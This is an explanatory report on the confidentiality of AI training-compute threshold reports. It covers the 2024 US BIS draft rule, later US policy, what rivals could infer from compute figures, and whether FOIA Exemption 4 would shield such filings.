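# Confidentiality of AI training-run reports: public disclosure, leaks and exposure to competitors

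## What is a threshold-crossing report, and who receives one?

A threshold-crossing report is a notice to a government that an AI training run has passed, or will pass, a set amount of computation. The company developing the model normally files it, and a cloud company that owns the computers may have to file its own. Governments want these notices because a very large training run is an early sign that a more capable model is on the way, often months before anyone outside the company can try it. Developers are wary of them because rivals would also like to know how big a run is, when it happens and which machines it uses, and a developer that gives those facts to an agency no longer decides who reads them.

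In the United States, the worry is partly hypothetical. The federal government drafted a requirement to file such reports in 2024, but it never took effect, and as of December 2026 nothing equivalent has replaced it. The draft still shows in some detail what an American report would contain and who would receive it.

### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People write these totals as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25, a tenth as much.

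Lawmakers could have picked another trigger, such as a model's abilities or its training data, but compute is easier to work with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: outsiders can detect large runs because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can restrict access to the advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Compute also suits advance notice. A developer has to plan its computing budget before training, so a rule can apply before a run starts, when there is no model to test.

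Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that covers almost no developers in one year may cover many a few years later. The figures also come from the developers themselves, and according to Ansari, neither the EU, the US nor the UK has an independent technical way to check them. This affects secrecy as well as enforcement, because an agency that cannot measure a run has to ask the developer for a written figure, which can then be disclosed or leaked.

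### Event reports and customer rosters

A threshold-crossing report is also called an event report, because it exists only when an event has happened or is planned. A customer roster, by contrast, is a standing list of a cloud provider's customers, which the provider keeps whether or not any of them ever trains a large model.

Rosters come from "know your customer" rules, which governments first imposed on banks. In the version Ansari describes for computing, a cloud provider verifies the identity of anyone who buys large-scale access, along with a company's real owners, key personnel and stated purpose. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. A roster shows who could be training a large model, while an event report shows that a named company is doing so or will be by a certain date.

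In practice, a roster can be used to produce event reports. Cloud providers already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, on what kind of chip, and with what networking and power draw, because they need the data for billing and for spotting fraud. They therefore have much of the information needed for a report before any government asks for it. One proposal that Ansari discusses would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

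### The 2024 proposal

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule to carry out the reporting section of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2024). It would require a report for any training run using more than 10^26 operations, or for acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. A large cluster meant a set of machines joined by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

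A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum, but the cluster trigger in effect targeted machines that could cross the model threshold within weeks. It was also narrower than the one in Biden's order, which had set the networking speed at 100 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

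BIS also had to decide how to count operations. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and the draft counted each such step as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would arrive at 5 × 10^25 for a run exactly at the 10^26 threshold. The draft defined a training run very broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. It left unclear whether a company should add up the separate stages of training one model.

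In the first of two reporting steps, a company would email BIS a notice of its "applicable activities", due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The law blog Inside Government Contracts stressed that this included planned activities as well as actual ones. Each notice had to cover plans for the next six months, so one due on 15 April would cover everything planned until 15 October. Because notices were due every three months, a run planned well in advance would appear in two of them before it began, and BIS could see if the schedule had slipped.

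BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. Mayer Brown read the existing survey regulations as allowing a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for failure to comply.

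Most of the sensitive detail would have come in the answers and not in the opening email:

| What a report may hold | How BIS would have obtained it |
|---|---|
| Filer's name | From the first notice |
| Compute used or planned | The notice would show that a run exceeds 10^26 operations; an exact figure would depend on BIS's questions |
| Dates | The notice would place a planned run inside a six-month window; closer dates would depend on the questions |
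| Cluster size and location | Biden's order told Commerce to collect the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster |
| Security measures | From questions on physical and cyber protection of the training process and of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model |
| Test results | From questions on red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model |

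The questions also had to cover who owns and holds the model weights, and BIS could add others on safety, reliability or national security. Because the draft had no fixed set of questions, a developer could not tell in advance how much it would have to disclose.

Few companies would have filed reports. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms, and said that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. The reports would have gone to BIS, which promised to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the statute it relied on to demand them. But BIS carries out its industrial surveys at the request of other bodies, including parts of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA, and the draft did not specify which of them would see the AI answers.

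The government has already received some reports of this general kind, so the question of who can obtain them matters even without a rule. On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of the relevant type. The agency's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes the survey as a pilot. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce proposes new reporting requirement for advanced AI developers* reports that BIS had collected initial responses from major developers and computing providers by the time it published the draft rule.

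The proposed rule appears never to have been finalised. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still lists it as proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), though that entry relies on a copy from November 2024. The draft had cited both Biden's order and the Defense Production Act. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, in January 2025, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. This removed the instruction to collect this information from developers on an ongoing basis, but it could not repeal the Defense Production Act, which is an act of Congress.

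### What is in force in December 2026

No published federal rule requires a developer to tell the US government about a training run. The nearest federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no compute threshold. Instead, agencies are to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing.

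The framework is meant to let developers ask whether a model still under development meets the definition, and a developer that asks reveals that the model exists. Asking is voluntary, though, and would probably happen late in development. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

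The framework is secret, so it could contain a clause about training runs, though nothing in the order or in the reporting on the framework points to one. According to sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to release the framework and meant to share the details only with participating companies. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Conner also called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, so it may be less voluntary in practice than on paper.

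The White House also has an accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, to outside assessment, and to an independent board-level committee that reviews progress reports on those controls. The reports therefore go to a company's own board rather than to a federal agency. Duball's account mentions no notice of training runs and no means of enforcement. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) likewise treats the accord as voluntary self-regulation.

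Congress may change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills under consideration as of 4 December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, but all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They rely mainly on evaluations and controls on release, and it is not clear that any of them would require a notice when a run crosses a threshold. The SAFE AI draft comes closest, because it would let the regulator make companies specify, and keep to, limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to developing a model. Computing power is an obvious input, and the regulator could hardly enforce a limit on it without asking companies for figures.

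There are more rules outside Washington. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares those that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union requires notice to the European Commission when a model reaches, or is going to reach, 10^25 operations.

### The Freedom of Information Act and the routes of exposure

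Once a US federal agency holds a report, anyone, including a competitor, can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without giving a reason. The agency must release the report unless one of the law's exemptions covers it. Businesses mostly rely on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. FOIA does not apply to private companies, so it does not cover a customer roster that stays in a cloud provider's files or an assessment that an outside auditor delivers only to a developer, unless an agency obtains a copy.

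Lawful disclosure is one of three routes by which the contents of a report could reach a rival. FOIA is its best-known form, but an agency might also publish information because another law requires it, or because officials have discretion to publish and think the public should know. In each case, the developer may get a chance to object beforehand.

A report could also be leaked or stolen. An official could pass it to a reporter or a future employer, an intruder could copy it from a government system, or someone could send it to the wrong address. In its draft, BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. The same draft had companies send their first notices by email.

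The remaining route is inference from public information, which may not require a report at all. Large runs draw a lot of power at a steady rate, and infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre, as Ansari describes. These signals are coarse, and power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Researchers have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but they used measurements from inside the computing cluster, which a rival would not normally have. A report cannot newly expose anything a competitor can already infer this way. Inference can also make a partial disclosure more revealing. At most 15 companies were above the thresholds in 2024, so removing the filer's name from a report might not have hidden who sent it.

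## What could a competitor learn from a single report?

A rival that obtained a complete threshold-crossing report would see how large a training run was, when it took place and which machines it used. It could also calculate figures that aren't in the report, such as how efficiently the developer runs its chips and roughly how much text the model was trained on. How much it could calculate would depend on what it already knew. Outside researchers routinely estimate these figures, though often with large errors, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some sensitive measurements themselves.

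### Dates and hardware efficiency

The compute used in a run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × maximum speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that they achieve in practice. It falls short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large distributed runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods guide to a public database of AI models.

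Suppose a developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Together they can perform at most 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second. At 40% utilisation they perform about 4 × 10^19 per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Now suppose a report shows that the run crossed the 10^26 threshold after only 20 days. The chips could have performed at most 1.71 × 10^26 operations in that time, so utilisation was about 58.5%.

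That figure is an engineering secret. It is above Epoch AI's typical range, and it means the developer gets nearly one and a half times as much training from each chip as a rival running at 40%. The rival would need another 46,000 chips to keep pace. The rival would not learn how the developer did it, which is the more valuable part of the secret, but its engineers would know that a large improvement is possible and worth looking for.

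The calculation depends heavily on its inputs. A 20-day crossing fits several quite different clusters:

| Number of chips | Maximum speed per chip (operations per second) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 989 trillion (16-bit) | 58.5% |
| 120,000 | 989 trillion (16-bit) | 49% |
| 146,000 | 989 trillion (16-bit) | 40% |
| 100,000 | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 29% |

A rival who knew only the dates could not tell whether a developer was unusually efficient, had more chips, or was using a faster 8-bit format rather inefficiently. Rough dates add further uncertainty. If the 20 days could be off by three in either direction, utilisation in the first row could be anywhere from 51% to 69%.

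The location of the cluster would help a rival estimate utilisation, because buildings of this size appear in public records of power supply. Epoch AI estimates the power draw of a training cluster by multiplying the rated power of each chip (700 watts for an H100) by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. By that method, 100,000 H100s draw about 138 megawatts. A rival that knew the site's power draw could reverse the calculation to estimate the number of chips, then use the dates in the report to estimate utilisation. The result would be approximate, since one site can host several jobs at once. Ansari found no published study of how often power data lead to false detections of AI training.

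### Model size and training data

Another common rule links compute to the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, which adds four. In a mixture-of-experts model, where only some of the parameters are active for any given token, the rule counts only those.

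A report would give the number of training operations, so a rival that could guess either the number of active parameters or the number of training tokens could calculate the other. If it believed that a model trained with 10^26 operations had 800 billion active parameters, it would calculate about 21 trillion tokens. If it instead believed that the developer used 30 trillion tokens, it would calculate about 560 billion active parameters. The rival could then copy the developer's balance between parameters and tokens, which is one of the main design choices in training a language model.

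People already publish guesses about the size and training of AI models. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes testing a released model on obscure facts to estimate its parameter count, studying how it splits up text to infer the mix of training data, and asking it about dates to estimate when it was trained. Developers also tend to size models to fit the memory of the machines that will run them, so a commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* used the memory of recent Google and Nvidia systems to guess that Anthropic's Mythos has about 10 trillion total parameters and an OpenAI model known as Spud has 6–7 trillion, with perhaps 800 billion active in each. A report that named the type of chip would make such estimates easier, although developers do not always train and run a model on the same hardware.

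If a rival guesses the number of active parameters wrongly, its estimate of the training text will be wrong by the same factor. For example, if the model with 10^26 operations really had 400 billion active parameters, the rival's estimate of 21 trillion tokens would be half the true figure. A rival would also overestimate the text used in pretraining, the first and more general stage, if the reported total included reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model generates answers and learns from scores. Generating those answers takes computation that the rule of six does not describe. The BIS draft did not settle whether to add the stages together, so a rival might not know whether the total included both.

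### Budget and release plans

A rival could estimate the cost of a run from the number of chips and the dates. In the example above, 100,000 chips running for 20 days amount to 48 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the developer would have spent $96 million to reach the threshold. This estimate leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and earlier experiments.

A run's cost is probably one of the less damaging things a competitor could infer, because outsiders already publish estimates of total spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, another Epoch AI publication, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A $96 million run would be about 1% of that quarter's spending. A competitor who knew the run's cost would learn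 little about what the company could afford, but might learn how much it was willing to spend on one model.

Release plans are harder to estimate from outside, and a report would reveal more about them. If a rival learned that a run had taken 20 days to reach 10^26 operations, it could calculate that the run was adding about 5 × 10^24 a day. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months. If the pace held, this run would finish with between 4.5 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations, and the rival could estimate when training was likely to end.

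The quarterly notices in the BIS draft would have given even earlier warning. A notice filed on 15 April would cover a run starting in mid-October, which might last until January or February. A rival that saw the notice in April would have nine or ten months to bring forward its own launch, cut prices or sign long contracts with customers before the new model was ready. Plans change, and a developer may never release a model it trains. But until a developer announces a model, its schedule is probably among the most closely guarded facts in the report.

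### How good are outside estimates?

Secrecy protects less if competitors can already estimate what the report contains. Epoch AI prefers to estimate the number of operations used in training from a model's design and training data, but it uses hardware details when those are unavailable. For ImageGPT, a 2020 model, OpenAI had disclosed that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia chip. Epoch AI multiplied this time by the chip's maximum speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

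When a developer doesn't disclose enough to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI can estimate it from test results. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find how much compute would normally produce the model's score. This works only if the developer is about as efficient as those it is compared with. If its algorithms are better, the estimate will be too high.

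Epoch AI grades each entry in its database by the least certain of three figures: compute, parameters and data. Each grade corresponds to a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The range extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for the best entries, 10 for the next group and 31 for the most speculative. GPT-4 is in the last group because its compute estimate rests on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. For a speculative compute estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the range runs from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. An exact figure in a report would remove almost all of that uncertainty.

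Utilisation figures are even scarcer. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models in an analysis of what drives the growth of training compute. Rivals may be able to estimate utilisation somewhat better, because they run similar clusters and hire each other's staff, but there is no public measure of how much better.

Developers have sometimes revealed a model's scale less formally. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as saying that each major GPT number stood for a hundredfold increase. A competitor who knew this convention could infer something about a model's size from its name.

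### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Outsiders rarely get to check their compute estimates, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer. These included some models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high, but did not say which models the statement covered, so outsiders still could not calculate how wrong they had been about any one of them. Overestimates are what one would expect if outsiders had judged an efficient developer by the standards of less efficient ones.

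The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that AI companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons and that publishing it would have a competitive downside. He thought the issue had become too important for secrecy, because regulators might be relying on a threshold that missed capable models.

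OpenAI had made a similar choice on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing important results in mathematics. Pachocki conceded that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

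Outsiders soon learned a lot from the record, which covered 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. gw matched the sudden improvement to public remarks by the company's president about Spud and estimated that five or six months separated that model from GPT-6.2. However, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admitted that its test set was small.

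A weak spell of almost three years in pretraining reveals more than the size of any one run, and a threshold-crossing report would not normally include it. Loss shows what a developer got for its computing power, which a compute figure alone does not show. Leading laboratories had long regarded their loss curves as some of their most sensitive research information, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on Anthropic's decision to publish its own curve alongside Kaplan's remarks. That chart also included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, and the November one scored well above anything Anthropic had on sale. A developer that publishes such a chart discloses that a new model exists and roughly when it appeared, which is one of the main things a threshold-crossing report would reveal.

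Both companies chose what to publish and when, a choice that a mandatory report would not allow. They still guard other material closely. A month before its disclosure, Anthropic had given the evaluation group METR extensive access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

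### The existence of a report

A rival that finds out a company has filed a report, even a sealed one, learns that the company is running or planning a training run above the threshold. The less the rival expected this, the more it learns. In information theory, an event that someone had assigned probability *p* carries log2(1/*p*) bits of information, where one bit is what a person learns from the toss of a fair coin.

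Suppose rivals think there is a 95% chance that a leading developer will file a report this quarter. Learning that it has filed gives them only 0.07 bits of information, because they expected it, while learning that it has not filed gives them 4.3 bits. For a little-known start-up with a 5% chance of filing, these values are reversed. Secrecy about who has filed therefore protects newcomers most when they file, and established companies most when they do not. Some laws put the names of large developers on public lists, which reveals part of this information anyway.

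Under the BIS draft, the absence of a report would have given rivals quite specific information, because notices covered plans for the next six months. A company that reported no plans in April would have been planning no qualifying run before mid-October, so a rival could safely take longer over its own model. Totals can also reveal information, because if an agency announced that three companies had filed in a quarter, each would know that exactly two others had.

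Outsiders try to infer a lot from small details, such as a date or whether a model crossed a threshold. METR's assessment included a chart of Anthropic models, some of which appeared only under labels such as "Model 4". dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public ones and guessed that they were versions of the same underlying models. dprkay also took Model 4 for a Mythos model because of its timing and high score. After Anthropic's statement about the 10^26 threshold, Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), sorted Claude models into those probably above it (Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5) and those probably below it (older Opus models). These guesses may be wrong.

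The same statement makes the absence of a report harder to interpret. If Anthropic can build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, an important model could be built in a quarter with no filing. Filings may also become less informative as more developers cross any fixed threshold. Defining the threshold relative to the largest run to date could help keep them informative. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 6 to 35 models will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a stable median of 14 to 16.

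### How quickly the information loses value

Some details in a report would lose their value to a competitor faster than others. A planned launch date is worth almost nothing after the launch. The size of a cluster stays useful a little longer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a cluster that held the record when its owner filed a report would have a quarter of the record capacity 14 months later.

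Compute totals soon go out of date because algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability, which halves the requirement every four to five months. A model that took 10^26 operations at the start of a year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 at the end of it, so a year-old report would be a poor guide to how much compute a rival needed.

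Utilisation seems to improve much more slowly. Across the 22 models in Epoch AI's sample, it rose about 1.1 times a year (range 1.0 to 1.2). At the central rate, the industry would take about four years to go from 40% to the 58.5% in the worked example. The sample is small, but it suggests that the number of chips and the exact dates, which together reveal utilisation, could be worth protecting for longer than the compute total.

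### Does compute still reveal much?

If better algorithms account for most progress, the size of a run should be a weaker clue to what the model can do. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60–80% for its share. In an extreme case, the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer operations, at a cost of around $500,000. A run of that size would be far below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

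Even a good measure of pretraining can be a poor guide to the finished model's capability. Kaplan gave the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture.

Compute still matters, however, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Many algorithmic improvements also work better in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique might save 10% of the compute at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. A rival that knows the scale of a run may therefore be able to guess which techniques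 were worth using.

The growing importance of algorithms also makes a compute figure more revealing in one respect. Anyone can test how capable a model is once it is on sale. If two models perform equally well and a leaked report shows that one took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the other 4 × 10^25, competitors would learn that the second developer had found a way, unknown to them, to get the same performance with about a fifth of the compute. A developer with unusually good algorithms might therefore have more reason to hide its compute figure when that figure is small.

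## Would the Freedom of Information Act force a report into public view?

The Act probably would not force a full report into public view. A rival that requested a threshold-crossing report from a US agency would most likely get a heavily redacted copy, because Exemption 4 covers most of what a developer would want to hide. But it may not cover the filer's name, and it does not cover facts the developer has already made public.

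Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets. It also lets an agency withhold other business information that is commercial or financial, came from a person outside the government (companies count as persons), and is privileged or confidential. For requests made after June 2016, the agency must also reasonably foresee harm from release, unless another law forbids release. If the requester sues, the agency has to prove that withholding the information was justified.

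### From competitive harm to ordinary secrecy

Courts have changed their minds most about the word "confidential". According to the Justice Department's guidance to other agencies, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*, courts in FOIA's early years looked mainly at whether the government had promised secrecy. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, adopted a stricter test in National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton. Under that test, business information was confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. Courts later added a third ground, that release would make an agency's programme less effective.

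In 1992 the same court narrowed the National Parks test in Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC, a case about nuclear safety reports. The court kept the test only for information that companies had to submit, mainly out of respect for precedent. Information that a company gave voluntarily was confidential if the company did not customarily publish it. Under these rules, answers to the mandatory survey that BIS sent to AI developers in January 2024 would have been harder to withhold than the same facts offered voluntarily.

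The Supreme Court ended the split in 2019, in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for five years of data on shops that accept food stamps. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld how much each took in food-stamp payments. After a trial, a district judge found the predicted competitive harm too speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocery trade group, took over the case. It lost in the appeals court but won 6–3 in the Supreme Court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

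FOIA does not define "confidential", so Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, looked for the word's ordinary meaning in 1966, when Congress passed the act. He found that it meant "private" or "secret", and that no dictionary or early case mentioned substantial competitive harm. He also saw no good reason to give the word one meaning for information a company had to submit and another for information it volunteered.

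Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, dissented in part. He agreed that requiring "substantial" harm went too far, but he would have required some genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Without that requirement, he argued, a business and an agency could keep information from the public whenever both wished to. Gorsuch called this a policy argument, according to the Justice Department's digest of the opinions, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*. He replied that Congress had also wanted companies to feel safe enough to cooperate with federal programmes. Fenster's *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption* describes the disagreement as one between the exemption's text and FOIA's general purpose of broad disclosure. Breyer's worry applies to AI reporting, because an agency that depends on developers for information may want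 secrecy as much as they do.

### What counts as a promise of secrecy

Under Argus Leader, business information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The private treatment is essential, but the Court did not decide whether the assurance is too, because the Department of Agriculture had long promised shops that it would protect their figures. The question is still open after the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023) and the Sixth Circuit's *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (May 2026). In a filing with the road safety regulator, Honda argued that the agency's past practice supplied the assurance, "if an assurance is required at all".

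The Justice Department advises agencies to consider both conditions anyway. An agency can give an express assurance of confidentiality in a letter to the company, a notice on its website or a regulation. An assurance can also be implied by circumstances such as an agency's long history of protecting similar records. The department took this approach from Department of Justice v. Landano, a 1993 case about FBI informants in which the Supreme Court refused to presume that every informant spoke in confidence but allowed courts to infer it from the circumstances. But if a form warns companies that the agency will publish their answers, the answers are no longer confidential once a company submits them.

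The BIS draft expressly promised to keep companies' answers confidential. A final rule with the same promise would satisfy this condition if the promise also covered the opening notice, which would show that a company was planning a run. Without an express promise, a developer would have to argue that the agency had implied one. That would be harder under a reporting programme with no history of its own, although the agency's handling of similar surveys could help.

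A promise also matters because Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold information but does not require it to, though other statutes may. In Argus Leader, the newspaper argued that even if the grocers won, the government might still choose to publish the figures. The Court was satisfied by the government's commitment not to release them unless a court ordered it to.

### Is a training run "commercial"?

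Some judges might not consider the size of a training run commercial information, though an AI company would probably think it obvious. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Labor Department had withheld 16,755 reports in which federal contractors listed their employees by job category, race and sex. The Ninth Circuit held that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit, and that the workforce figures met neither test.

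The department had argued that rivals could use the figures to infer a contractor's capacity. One contractor, Allied Universal, sells hours of security guards' time, so the number of guards it employs affects how many hours it can sell. The Ninth Circuit found this link too indirect because the reports left out wages, schedules and places of work, and overheads also mattered.

A requester could make the same point about training compute. A total of 2 × 10^26 operations describes how a developer made a model, not what the developer sells or at what price. A rival would have to combine the total with guesses about parameters, training text or utilisation to learn much about the business. The more guesses the rival needs, the stronger the comparison with Allied Universal's headcount.

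A developer would have good answers to this. The same opinion treats supply chains, contract terms and forecasts of future business as commercial. Renting 100,000 chips is a purchase, and a notice of a planned run is close to a forecast of a new product. Other courts also define "commercial" more broadly. The D.C. Circuit includes records that relate to the income-producing side of a business, and it has treated product safety data and details of nuclear plant operations as commercial. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit readily accepted that unpublished clinical study data were commercial because they related to developing a new drug. Training a model for sale is more like developing a drug than like counting employees. Most courts would probably accept the compute figure as commercial, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is the least certain to do so. FOIA lets people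 sue where they live, so a Californian requester could sue there.

Some answers to an agency's questions might also qualify as trade secrets. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains that courts use two definitions of the term, an older one from a legal treatise called the Restatement and one from a 1983 D.C. Circuit ruling. According to law.co's summary, a court in August 2026 applied the trade-secret part of the exemption to the meat company Tyson's emissions data and accounting method, which the court considered the foundation of a product's development. A description of how a developer keeps its chips busy would have a similar claim to protection, but a bare total of operations would have a weaker one because it does not describe a method.

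### Could an agency hide who filed?

The filer's name is harder to protect than the technical figures. In a 2023 D.C. Circuit case, the federal Bureau of Prisons had withheld the names of companies that helped it obtain pentobarbital for executions, because publicity might lead to harassment and lost business. The court held that a name must be commercial "in and of itself", and that the harm from disclosing it does not make it commercial. It sent the case back to give the bureau another chance to justify withholding the names.

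The bureau won the second time. In March 2024 a district judge ruled that the names were commercial because they appeared in government contracts and so revealed that the companies had sold something, according to the Justice Department's digest of the ruling, *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. DOJ*. The names also revealed part of each company's customer list, by showing that the government was a customer.

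This reasoning does not easily apply to a threshold-crossing report, because a developer that files a compulsory report has not sold the government anything. Its name alone shows only that it is carrying out or planning a large run. That may be the most valuable fact in a little-known start-up's report, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a name is not commercial just because it is valuable to a rival. The start-up would have to persuade a court that preparing a large model is itself part of its basic commercial operations, which is a reasonable but untested argument.

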